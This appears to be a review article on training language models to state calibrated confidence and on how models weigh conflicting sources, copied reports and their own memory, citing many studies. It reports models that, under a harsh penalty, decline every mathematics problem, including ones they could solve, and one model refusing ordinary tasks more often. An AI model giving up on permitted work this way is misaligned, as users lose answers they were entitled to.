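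With the doubled penalty, the model's accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if it was giving up more often on hard questions. A developer could miss this if overall accuracy was still rising during training. On DeepMath the model gave up completely, and some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

On BigMath, the doubled penalty did almost no harm, even on hard problems that the model usually got wrong. A model trained with an unsafe reward therefore does not always learn to exploit it, and Tan, Lin and colleagues leave open when it will. Their conditions describe the best strategy under a reward, not whether training will reach it, so a safe reward does not guarantee good results either. Another reward that met the conditions, and punished overconfidence more heavily, cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath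 problems to 33.1%.

A developer who wants a model to decline whenever its chance of being right is below 50% might accept "Unknown" as an answer to hard HotpotQA questions. But few developers would want a model that declines every mathematics problem, including those it could have solved.

### The habit of stating high numbers

Reinforcement learning can only reward the outputs that a model tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many answers were wrong. If π is the probability that the model states a particular number, the training signal for that number is

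π · (expected reward for that number − average expected reward)

When a model states 30% confidence in only one of a thousand responses, training provides very little signal in favour of 30%, even if 30% is the right number.

In one study, training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC. The model mostly stated one of a few confidence values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy but did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues found that AUROC rose, possibly because they started from a model without post-training.

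The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning begins. For each question, the model writes 50 answers. The target confidence for an answer is

½ · (share of the 50 answers that are right) + ½ · (1 if this answer is right, 0 if it is wrong)

If 30 of the 50 answers are right, each right answer gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one a target of 0.3. The targets average 0.6, the model's success rate, but are still higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The training uses the same number of examples for each target value, and the model learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones. Across 16 tests, five reinforcement learning methods had better calibration and discrimination, and similar accuracy, when they started from this stage. Damani and colleagues' own preliminary training reduced accuracy outside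 mathematics, so the design of this stage seems to matter.

### Using the reasoning as evidence

RLCR judges only the final answer and its confidence. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two numbers, a confidence *r* that its reasoning is sound and a confidence *q* that its answer is right. They then subtract a further penalty from RLCR's reward:

λ₁(*q* − *r*)² for a right answer, and λ₂*r*² for a wrong one

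The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalty. A right answer gets the highest reward when the model is confident in both the answer and the reasoning. A wrong answer gets a lower reward if the model was confident in its reasoning.

This penalty has a side effect. If both weights equal λ, the expected reward is highest at

*q* = *p* / (1 + λ*p*(1 − *p*)),

which is below the true probability. With *p* = 0.6 and λ = 1, the best number to state is about 48%. RL-ARC therefore gives up strictly honest reporting in exchange for a pull towards caution. That could help on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident, and it may explain part of the method's success. Lee and Lee trained several models on mathematics and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems and six sets of other questions.

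| Model and reward | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, correctness | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| Llama 8B, correctness | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama 8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

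RL-ARC produces better calibration than RLCR, and the gap is larger outside mathematics. The loss in accuracy depends on the model. On mathematics, Qwen3 lost half a point compared with the correctness reward, while the Llama model, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, lost 2.8 points with RL-ARC and 7.4 with RLCR. The claim that RLCR rewards honest confidence without reducing accuracy holds for the best possible strategy, but a real training run may not reach that strategy.

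Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, supervise confidence during the reasoning. Their method, RLCM, interrupts a line of reasoning at several points and makes the model answer several times from each. The share of right answers shows how promising the reasoning was at that point. A probe on the model's activations estimates the same thing, and the reward is

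correctness (1 or −1) + λ · (average probe confidence at promising points − average at unpromising points)

If the probe's output averages 0.7 at promising points and 0.4 at unpromising ones, the second part is 0.3λ. This rewards reasoning in which the probe scores good stretches higher than bad ones, without requiring an exact probability at each point.

On five mathematics tests, RLCM was about as accurate as the correctness reward (61.8% against 62.1%), and its ECE was lower than that of a probe on the model trained only for correctness (0.091 against 0.130). Its ECE was also much lower than the probe's on programming (0.051 against 0.130) but only slightly lower on logic and science, and its accuracy was a little higher on all three. RLCR did much worse in the same experiment, with an ECE of 0.562 on science questions and accuracy there ten points below that of the correctness reward.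 However, it had a lower ECE than RLCM on the easiest mathematics test (0.065 against 0.133).

The comparison with RLCR changes both the training method and the source of the confidence score, which is a number the model states in RLCR and a reading from a probe in RLCM. RLCM can help a developer decide when to stop or distrust a line of reasoning, but it doesn't teach the model to tell a user how sure it is.

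### Rewarding accurate self-judgement

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train for faithfulness, the match between a model's stated confidence and how consistently it gives an answer. In their method, RLMF, the model attaches a confidence to each sentence of a response. It also predicts the share of those numbers that will turn out to be close to its real consistency. The accuracy of this prediction is

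*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Reinforcement learning strengthens the responses that score above average in their group. When a response is more faithful than average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its training signal by 1 + *Z*. A prediction of 90% when the actual share is 50% gives a multiplier of 1.84, and a perfect prediction gives 2. The reward also includes terms for correctness and ordinary calibration, to keep the model from becoming more faithful by becoming less correct or less well calibrated.

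The models were trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten sets of questions, including mathematics. On a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. After the same training without the multiplier, Llama scored 0.77 and Qwen only 0.51, because Qwen improved on trivia but got worse on several other subjects. The best commercial model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.70 with a prompt designed to improve faithfulness. Another model can turn the trained models' confidence numbers into phrases such as "probably" with almost no loss of faithfulness.

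Accuracy did not fall when Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained the model on the questions where it rated its own faithfulness highest and lowest. When they picked training questions at random instead, Qwen's average accuracy dropped from 55% to 23%, although its faithfulness still rose to 0.76.

### What a model learns from confidence training

Models can learn to state their confidence more accurately without reinforcement learning. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B answer each training question several times. They measured how often the most common answer appeared and how accurate the model usually was at that level of agreement. If answers with 70% agreement were right 55% of the time, the model learned to give such answers with about 55% confidence.

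Training cut GPT-4.1 mini's expected calibration error (ECE) on school mathematics problems from 0.75 to 0.04 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.76. Accuracy barely changed, since the training taught the model its own most common answers rather than the correct ones. The gains were smaller in medicine, law and other new areas. Learning to rate single answers did not reliably make a model better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, or vice versa. Training on both tasks gave broader gains.

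*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) did find transfer between tasks. Llama 3.1 8B was trained to decide whether to answer a question or delegate it, as in Ackerman's Delegate Game. The training labels were only "answer" or "delegate", yet the model's stated confidence, which had weakly matched its uncertainty over the answer options before training, matched it more closely afterwards. The model's activations also held more information about that uncertainty at the point where it reported its confidence, and changing the activations along the relevant directions altered its reports while largely preserving the accuracy of its answers. The study concludes that training routes an existing signal into reports and decisions. Delegating and rating confidence both require judging a single question, which may be why this transfer worked when transfer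 to comparing two questions did not.

That existing signal is uncertainty over the possible answers, which is not the same as the chance of being right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested which of the two models learn to report. They trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion weights, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Accuracy here means the probability that a model gives to the correct option. They compared the trained confidence with this accuracy and with consistency, defined as

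consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*,

where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the *M* options. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option, right or wrong, and 0 if it picks at random.

Training raised the average correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73 on new topics, though part of the change may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of asking the model to state it. On arithmetic, where the new topics closely resembled the training topics, one Qwen model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On new medical topics, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although on many questions it almost always chose the same wrong option.

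Yax and colleagues found that models learn early in training to match their confidence to how consistently they give an answer, and that this carries over to other subjects. They learn to match it to accuracy later, and only on questions similar to the training questions. Training on trivia could therefore teach a model to doubt its date for a bridge if it gives a different date each time, but probably not if it always repeats the same false date. To catch repeated errors, a developer would need training questions similar to the ones users will ask.

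## Weighing sources that disagree

Only outside evidence can correct a model that gives the same false date every time, and outside sources often disagree. Suppose the model looks up a bridge's opening date and finds 1932 in an official register and 1934 in two social media posts. How much the posts should count against the register depends on how often each source is right and whether one post copied the other.

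### How reliability should change a belief

Suppose the bridge must have opened in one of these two years, and the model has no other reason to favour either. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, multiplies the starting odds by one factor for each source:

odds after the reports = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × …, with *L* = *r*/(1 − *r*)

If a register gives a date as 1932 and two posts give it as 1934, the weight of each source depends on how often it is right. A register that is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to give 1932 if that is the true year as if the true year is 1934, so it favours 1932 by 9 to 1. A post that is right 70% of the time favours 1934 by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. If the two writers found the date separately, the factors for their posts multiply to about 5.4 to 1. If the second writer copied the first, the second post would have repeated any year the first one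 gave, so it adds no evidence and the odds stay at about 2.3 to 1.

| Posts that give 1934 | Odds from the posts alone | Odds after including the register | Probability of 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, one copied from the other | 2.3 to 1 for 1934 | 3.9 to 1 for 1932 | 79% |
| Two independent | 5.4 to 1 for 1934 | 1.7 to 1 for 1932 | 62% |
| Three independent | 12.7 to 1 for 1934 | 1.4 to 1 for 1934 | 41% |

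Three independent posts therefore outweigh the register, although each is much less reliable. Agreement counts for even more when there are many possible wrong answers, because people who make separate mistakes rarely arrive at the same one. If the bridge could have opened in any of eleven years, and wrong reports are spread evenly over the ten wrong ones, a post favours its year over any other by 0.7/0.03, or about 23 to 1. The register favours its year by 90 to 1, but two independent posts that agree favour theirs by about 544 to 1.

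Sources can also be partly dependent. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) recalls Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two papers that rely on one wire-service report give him more evidence than the second copy, but less than two papers that did their own reporting. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for *k* sources whose errors follow a bell curve with the same spread and have a correlation of ρ. Together they are worth

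*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of them is ever worth more than two.

### Learning which sources to trust

Sources seldom come with a known reliability, but some have a track record. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) starts by treating every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *c* correct and *w* incorrect reports, the expected reliability is then

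(*c* + 1) / (*c* + *w* + 2)

A register with 17 right entries and one wrong one gets a reliability estimate of 90%, and an author with six right posts and two wrong ones gets 70%. A source with no record gets 50%, so its choice between two answers should not change the odds.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a source's false claim more often when the prompt listed a higher past accuracy for that source. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested ways for an AI agent to update its memory when statements conflict. Bayesian updating scored 100 when it had the true reliability of each source, but 67.1 when it treated all sources as equally reliable, slightly worse than keeping the latest statement.

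Agreement between sources is also evidence about their reliability. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model a source as either reliable, so it reports the truth, or unreliable, so its report is unrelated to the truth. Suppose each post has a 40% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable post picks one of the two years at random. Each post is then right 70% of the time. If a second, independent post agrees with the first, the chance that the first is reliable rises from 40% to 48%. If they disagree, it falls to 29%. If there were eleven possible years instead of two, agreement would raise it to 77%.

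Truth-discovery algorithms apply this idea to large sets of conflicting claims, such as databases that list different opening dates for thousands of bridges. A simple version works as follows:

1. Give every source the same weight, and choose the answer with the most weighted votes for each question.
2. Rate each source by how often it gave the chosen answer.
3. Use the ratings as new weights, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

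The algorithm needs no verified answers, but it can fail when sources copy each other. Imagine a set of yes-or-no questions on which a register is right 90% of the time, a local historian 80% and a blog 60%, each making mistakes independently. Two more websites copy every answer from the blog. The three identical sites outvote the other two sources on every question, so the algorithm adopts all of the blog's answers and rates the three sites as perfectly reliable. The register agrees with the blog on only 58% of the questions, so its rating is 58%, and repeating the steps changes neither the answers nor the ratings.

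Shared mistakes are the best clue to copying. Suppose two posts each give the right year 70% of the time, and there are ten possible wrong years. If the posts are independent, they give the same wrong year only 0.9% of the time. If one always copies the other, they do so 30% of the time, so a single shared error is about 33 times as likely with copying. A shared right answer is only 1.4 times as likely. Shao and colleagues point to methods for merging databases that infer such dependence from the data and weight the sources accordingly. These methods need sources that have answered many of the same questions, but a model checking one date may have only three web pages.

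Copying is common in the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched a sample of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 for close matches between outlets, and found at least one match for 18.9% of the articles. Most of the matches they checked came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or syndication. About a fifth were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages, which inflates the figure, but the sample also left out many articles' matches, which lowers it. The detector found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had reworded, so AI rewriting could make copies much harder to recognise.

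### Which sources models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion weights, choose between conflicting sources. They used invented people, buildings, events and other entities so that the models could not rely on memory. Each of the 7,440 conflicts consisted of two tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to say which value was right. The researchers attributed the tables to made-up government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media accounts, and measured

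source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | same tables without sources),

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the value in table A. If the labels raise it from 50% to 65%, the model prefers the source of table A by 15 percentage points. Many models favoured whichever table came first or second, so Schuster and colleagues showed every pair in both orders.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked governments first and newspapers second, followed by individuals and social media accounts. Eleven models preferred both governments and newspapers to either individuals or social media accounts. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

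This ranking is sensible if government agencies are more accurate about dates of birth, but the experiment cannot show that the models gave agencies the right weight, because invented sources have no track record. Nothing in the tables could settle most of the conflicts, yet most models usually picked a value even when "Can't be answered" was an option.

### When repetition counts as evidence

Schuster and colleagues then paired a claim from a government agency with the opposite claim from social media accounts, and presented the social media side in three ways.

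| Social media side | Average change in source preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 |
| One table that names both accounts | 6.2 |
| The same table twice, from one account | 30.0 |

A second account adds evidence only if it is independent of the first, and it should count equally whether it has its own table or shares one. Repeating a table from the same account should add no weight. But repeating the table made every model prefer social media to the government, whether the copy came from the same account or a second one. Naming two accounts in one table left the original preference in place. The amount of repeated text mattered far more than the number of sources. People show a related bias, the illusory truth effect, in which they rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

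The effect weakened a little when the prompt included an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources and a warning that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". In most cases, however, the original ranking did not return.

Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues made a copy of Gemma 3 4B and trained it to answer prompts with a repeated table as the original model answered them without the repetition. The training minimised

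0.2 · *D*(original without repetition ‖ copy without repetition) + 0.8 · *D*(original without repetition ‖ copy with repetition),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second makes it ignore the repetition. The training used newspapers and private individuals, and the test used governments and social media.

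Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government table conflicted with an unsourced one, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The effect fell by 78.3% when the government table conflicted with one from social media. These results come from one small model and a multiple-choice task in which software could simply have deleted the duplicate table. The method also preserves the model's original ranking of sources, even if that ranking is wrong.

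Metales and colleagues tested how repetition affects two small open models and two Gemini models. They showed each model false claims about invented people, with reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
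|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| Phi-4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The models had no way of telling true claims about invented people from false ones, so they accepted both at nearly the same rates. The error is therefore the rise in acceptance from one report to three copies, which was large in the two small models and not statistically significant in the Gemini models. The small models also ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to it. Three copies of one story are worth as much as one report, so it should have accepted about 64% of claims, as it did with one report. When "Unsure" was an allowed answer, it more sensibly chose that for every claim with the note.

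In another test, Metales and colleagues grouped the copies automatically and showed the model only one report from each group. Phi-4 then accepted 9% of copied lies, down from well over half, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. The method worked less well when a language model had reworded the reports and added invented details. It does not work against outlets that agree on a lie without copying each other's text.

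*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested already gave exact repetitions much less weight than their response to a single message would predict. Telling a model to count every source only once can make its estimates less accurate. Shao and colleagues gave models puzzles with two sources and three reports from each, and stated how closely the reports from one source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without further help. When each source's reports were independent, the instruction to count each source once made both models discard useful evidence and raised the average squared error of their probabilities by 0.044. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent, but more accurate when they were copies. The best models can evidently do the calculation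 when told how the reports are related, but web pages seldom give that information.

### What models say about their own preferences

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any conflicting facts. They compared these ratings with the models' choices when facts conflicted, for 15 pairs of source types in each of the 13 models. In 38 of the 195 comparisons, the rating significantly favoured one source while the choices significantly favoured the other. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, rated older people as more credible but favoured claims from younger people when the facts conflicted.

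In 139 comparisons, the models' ratings of sources showed the same preferences as their choices, but significantly more strongly. The ratings also varied less between models than the choices did, perhaps because they reflect common opinions about credibility that all the models were trained on. A developer who wants to know how a model weighs sources has to test it on conflicting evidence, because the model's own description is wrong too often.

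Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch with real sources in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*. They asked 12 models to rank news outlets, research journals and online shops, then had them choose between items with equivalent content but different source labels. Agreement between the models' stated rankings and their choices varied widely across models and kinds of source. GPT-4.1 Mini appeared to favour outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but favoured those with more followers when it chose between articles.

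### Preferences that override the content

Khan and colleagues also asked models to choose between three real news articles on each of 3,855 events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models chose right-leaning outlets less often, partly because of the outlets' names. The models chose right-leaning articles more often when the researchers swapped the labels so that these articles appeared to come from left-leaning or centrist outlets. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist coverage.

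Some source preferences are reasonable. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its label was on health papers and only 19% of the time when it was on computer vision papers. Other preferences depended on superficial details. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it was identified by its full name, but in only 53% when it was identified by its X handle. A model that relies on names like this may also trust an impostor with a convincing name.

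*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, strongly preferred some sites over others when searching the web for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers moved each result through every position in the list, then compared pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other. They counted only cases where the model chose exactly one of the two. The model chose the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a preferred site and the better one came from a site the model tended to avoid, compared with 19% when it had no clear preference about either site and 2% when the sites were reversed.

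Models may prefer certain sites because a site's reputation can be useful evidence about details that a listing leaves out, such as whether a shop accepts returns. Song, Park and colleagues found support for this explanation when adding the missing information reduced the preferences. But a model that relies on reputation this heavily will often pass over the item that better fits the request. Training can also create these preferences. When the researchers trained models on pairs in which one site usually had the better item, the models learned to prefer the site itself.

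### What else persuades a model

Earlier research looked mainly at the content of the evidence. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contentious questions, such as whether longer website content ranks better on Google, and web pages supporting each answer. They found that models of the time relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question, while features that people value, such as scientific references or a neutral tone, made little difference. Relevance is a poor guide to truth, because anyone can write a false page that addresses a question directly.

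This matters most when nobody else has written about a subject. In early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine, a Swedish team published two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", an eye disease it had invented. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot later presented the disease as real and advised people to see specialists, although the papers contained obvious signs that they were fake.

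*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tested the same weakness under controlled conditions. The researchers published one page on each of 56 subjects with little reliable coverage, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro related questions. The planted pages appeared in 31% of the replies, nearly always as a cited source. The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used. A reply can cite a page without endorsing it, so the 31% figure doesn't measure how many users the pages would have misled.

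Chatbots do better with false stories that other sources have already exposed. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), six chatbots answered 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. According to Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026), the chatbots failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 replies, or 7%. The first page of search engine results offered only false information in 18 of 120 searches, or 15%. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links.

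Some replies traced a claim to its origin. ChatGPT noted that the numbers for a supposed petition in Taiwan seemed to come from Chinese state media. Meta AI, however, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, has found higher error rates in its audits of leading chatbots. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate at just over 28% in January 2026. The claims come from current news and change between audits, so these numbers do not clearly show whether chatbots are improving.

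The language of a question also affects whether chatbots repeat false claims. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favoured China. The chatbots repeated them 24% of the time in English and 33% of the time in Mandarin. They repeated claims about Taiwan more often (35%) than claims about the West (20%), probably because few international outlets cover Taiwanese local news. When asked about a petition in English, Mistral's chatbot said there was no credible evidence for it, but in Mandarin it confirmed the petition and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency.

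A chatbot that counts agreeing pages will get such questions wrong if most of the pages it finds repeat one government's account. A single independent correction can then be better evidence than many repetitions. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had examined and 76% of those that none had examined, according to Abu-Fadel. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to recognise as false, so their articles may not have caused the difference.

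### Who should rank the sources

A chatbot that searches the web has to rank sources to decide which pages to use. Developers already influence that ranking. Mistral told NewsGuard that its chatbot relies on vetted websites and blocks untrustworthy ones, but the chatbot still repeated 38% of the false claims across the two languages. In its published guidelines, OpenAI tells its models to rely on evidence from reliable sources, which leaves open who decides what is reliable.

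Lists of approved sources also give power to whoever writes them. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave two chatbots different political leanings by limiting the news outlets each could use. It warns that people who configure such systems could gain too much influence over public debate. Relying on outside ratings leaves the choice of sources to another organisation, which may have its own commercial or political interests.

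Khan and colleagues suggest letting users see and adjust a model's source preferences. This would help someone who knows a subject well and wants the model to trust specialist journals. It could also let people exclude every outlet that might correct them, so the case for user control is stronger for choosing what to read than for determining whether a claim is true.

Schuster and colleagues argue that there is "no perfect, context-free source hierarchy" for developers to build into models. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that interest groups can capture institutions and that marginalised people sometimes know more than official sources. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although a newspaper would normally rank above an individual.

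Track records can settle part of this dispute. If a register's dates for other bridges have usually matched the original records, the model has a reason to trust it on this one, whatever anyone thinks of the government that runs it. The same government's media may be much less accurate about its rivals, so the model needs to estimate reliability separately for each subject. This approach works for questions that someone can eventually check. It helps less with deciding which news coverage is fair, because people who disagree about politics will also disagree about which past reports were fair.

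## Weighing a source against the model's own memory

When the model recalls 1932 and a page gives 1934, its memory is another source, so the odds rule for conflicting sources applies. Suppose the model is right about 80% of the dates it recalls this confidently. Its memory then favours 1932 by 4 to 1. A page that is right 90% of the time favours 1934 by 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 9 to 4 for 1934, or 69%, and the model should switch. If the model overestimates its accuracy as 95%, or 19 to 1, it will keep 1932.

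When a model's memory conflicts with a single source, the model should follow whichever is more likely to be right. Poor calibration can make it choose the less reliable one. An overconfident model that is right on 60% of a set of questions but assigns 95% confidence to all its answers will reject documents that are 90% reliable, and so get 60% right instead of 90%. An underconfident model that is right 95% of the time but puts its chances at 60% will defer to posts that are right only 70% of the time.

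Discrimination, the ability to tell which answers from memory are likely to be right, also matters. Suppose a model's memory is right 99% of the time on half the questions and 61% of the time on the other half, while the documents are right 90% of the time on both. Always trusting memory gives 80% accuracy, and always trusting the documents gives 90%. A model that can tell the two halves apart, and uses memory for the first and the documents for the second, gets 94.5%.

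### Early experiments

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names. In one passage, the country on which the United States declared war in 1917 became Taiwan instead of Germany. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage and calculated

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

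A model trained on general questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions up to 75%. These rates rose with model size. Training on altered passages nearly eliminated the problem by teaching the model to follow any passage, but that behavior suits a reading test better than the open web.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapped names were too easy to spot. If London replaces Washington as the capital of the United States in a passage that still mentions the Washington Monument, the passage contradicts itself. Models resisted such passages, but they usually accepted the false answer when ChatGPT wrote a coherent passage supporting it. Rejecting the inconsistent passages is reasonable, since their contradictions are evidence of an error.

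When Xie and colleagues showed models one passage supporting the answer they remembered and one opposing it, the models tended to keep that answer. The paper calls this confirmation bias, but some of it is correct under the odds rule. Two equally reliable passages on opposite sides cancel out, so the answer should then depend on what the model remembers.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) also tested the opposite case, in which the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. Six models answered 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Each question came with a document that contained either the original answer or a changed one. The table shows two of the models.

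| | GPT-4o | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Only memory right: followed the document | 60.8% | 31.3% |
| Only memory right: kept its own answer | 32.7% | 58.5% |
| Only document right: followed the document | 90.3% | 90.1% |
| Only document right: kept its own answer | 4.1% | 4.2% |

GPT-4o seems far more easily misled by wrong documents than Claude Opus, but the effect on accuracy depends on how often documents are wrong. Both models answered about 46% of the questions correctly without a document and about 94% with a correct one. Suppose these rates hold, and a model never finds the answer when both the document and its own memory are wrong. If documents were right 90% of the time, GPT-4o would then answer 86% of questions correctly and Claude Opus 87%. If documents were right only half the time, GPT-4o would answer 55% correctly and Claude Opus 60%. GPT-4o's readiness to follow documents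 is therefore a small problem with a good medical reference and a larger one with unvetted web pages.

Models followed a document less often when the token probability of their own answer was higher, and when the document's value was extreme. GPT-4o recalled a maximum daily dose of 20 mg for one use of the drug olanzapine, where the reference gave 30 mg. It accepted an altered document that gave 45 mg but ignored one that gave 300 mg. This makes sense if the model's uncertainty is spread over doses near 20 mg, but it means the model is most likely to accept small errors, which a user is also least likely to notice.

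Wu and colleagues tried a simple correction. They took the model's answers with and without the document, ranked each answer's token probability against those of other answers produced the same way, and kept the answer that ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also made the model about four times as likely to keep its own wrong answer when the document was right.

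### Whether models mention the conflict

A model that follows a document against its own memory can still warn the user. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models. They selected questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then had a language model write a convincing document supporting a wrong answer.

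On these questions, the models chose the document's wrong answer more often than their own. Only about a third of responses across this and two older tests pointed out the conflict. Gemini and the open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, so users didn't see some of the warnings.

Luo and colleagues also put the documents into realistic requests, such as updating a personal blog or drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the error most often, while Sonnet 5 refused more often. Models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. They did not flag errors more often when the text was for an official audience. The models themselves rated the documents' plausibility, so the result partly shows that a model flags claims it rates as unlikely.

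### Why the results conflict

Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether models stubbornly keep to their own memory when a source contradicts it, partly because the studies set different tasks. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) varied the task while keeping the questions the same. It paired each of 450 questions, such as who directed a film, with a sentence that confidently gave a wrong answer. The table shows how often five models adopted the wrong answer.

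| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence, then question | 99% | 98% | 98% | 85% | 96% |
| After answering in an earlier turn, obscure subjects | 95% | 95% | 96% | 85% | 64% |
| After answering in an earlier turn, famous subjects | 72% | 71% | 95% | 54% | 43% |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 8% | 6% | 12% | 51% | 71% |

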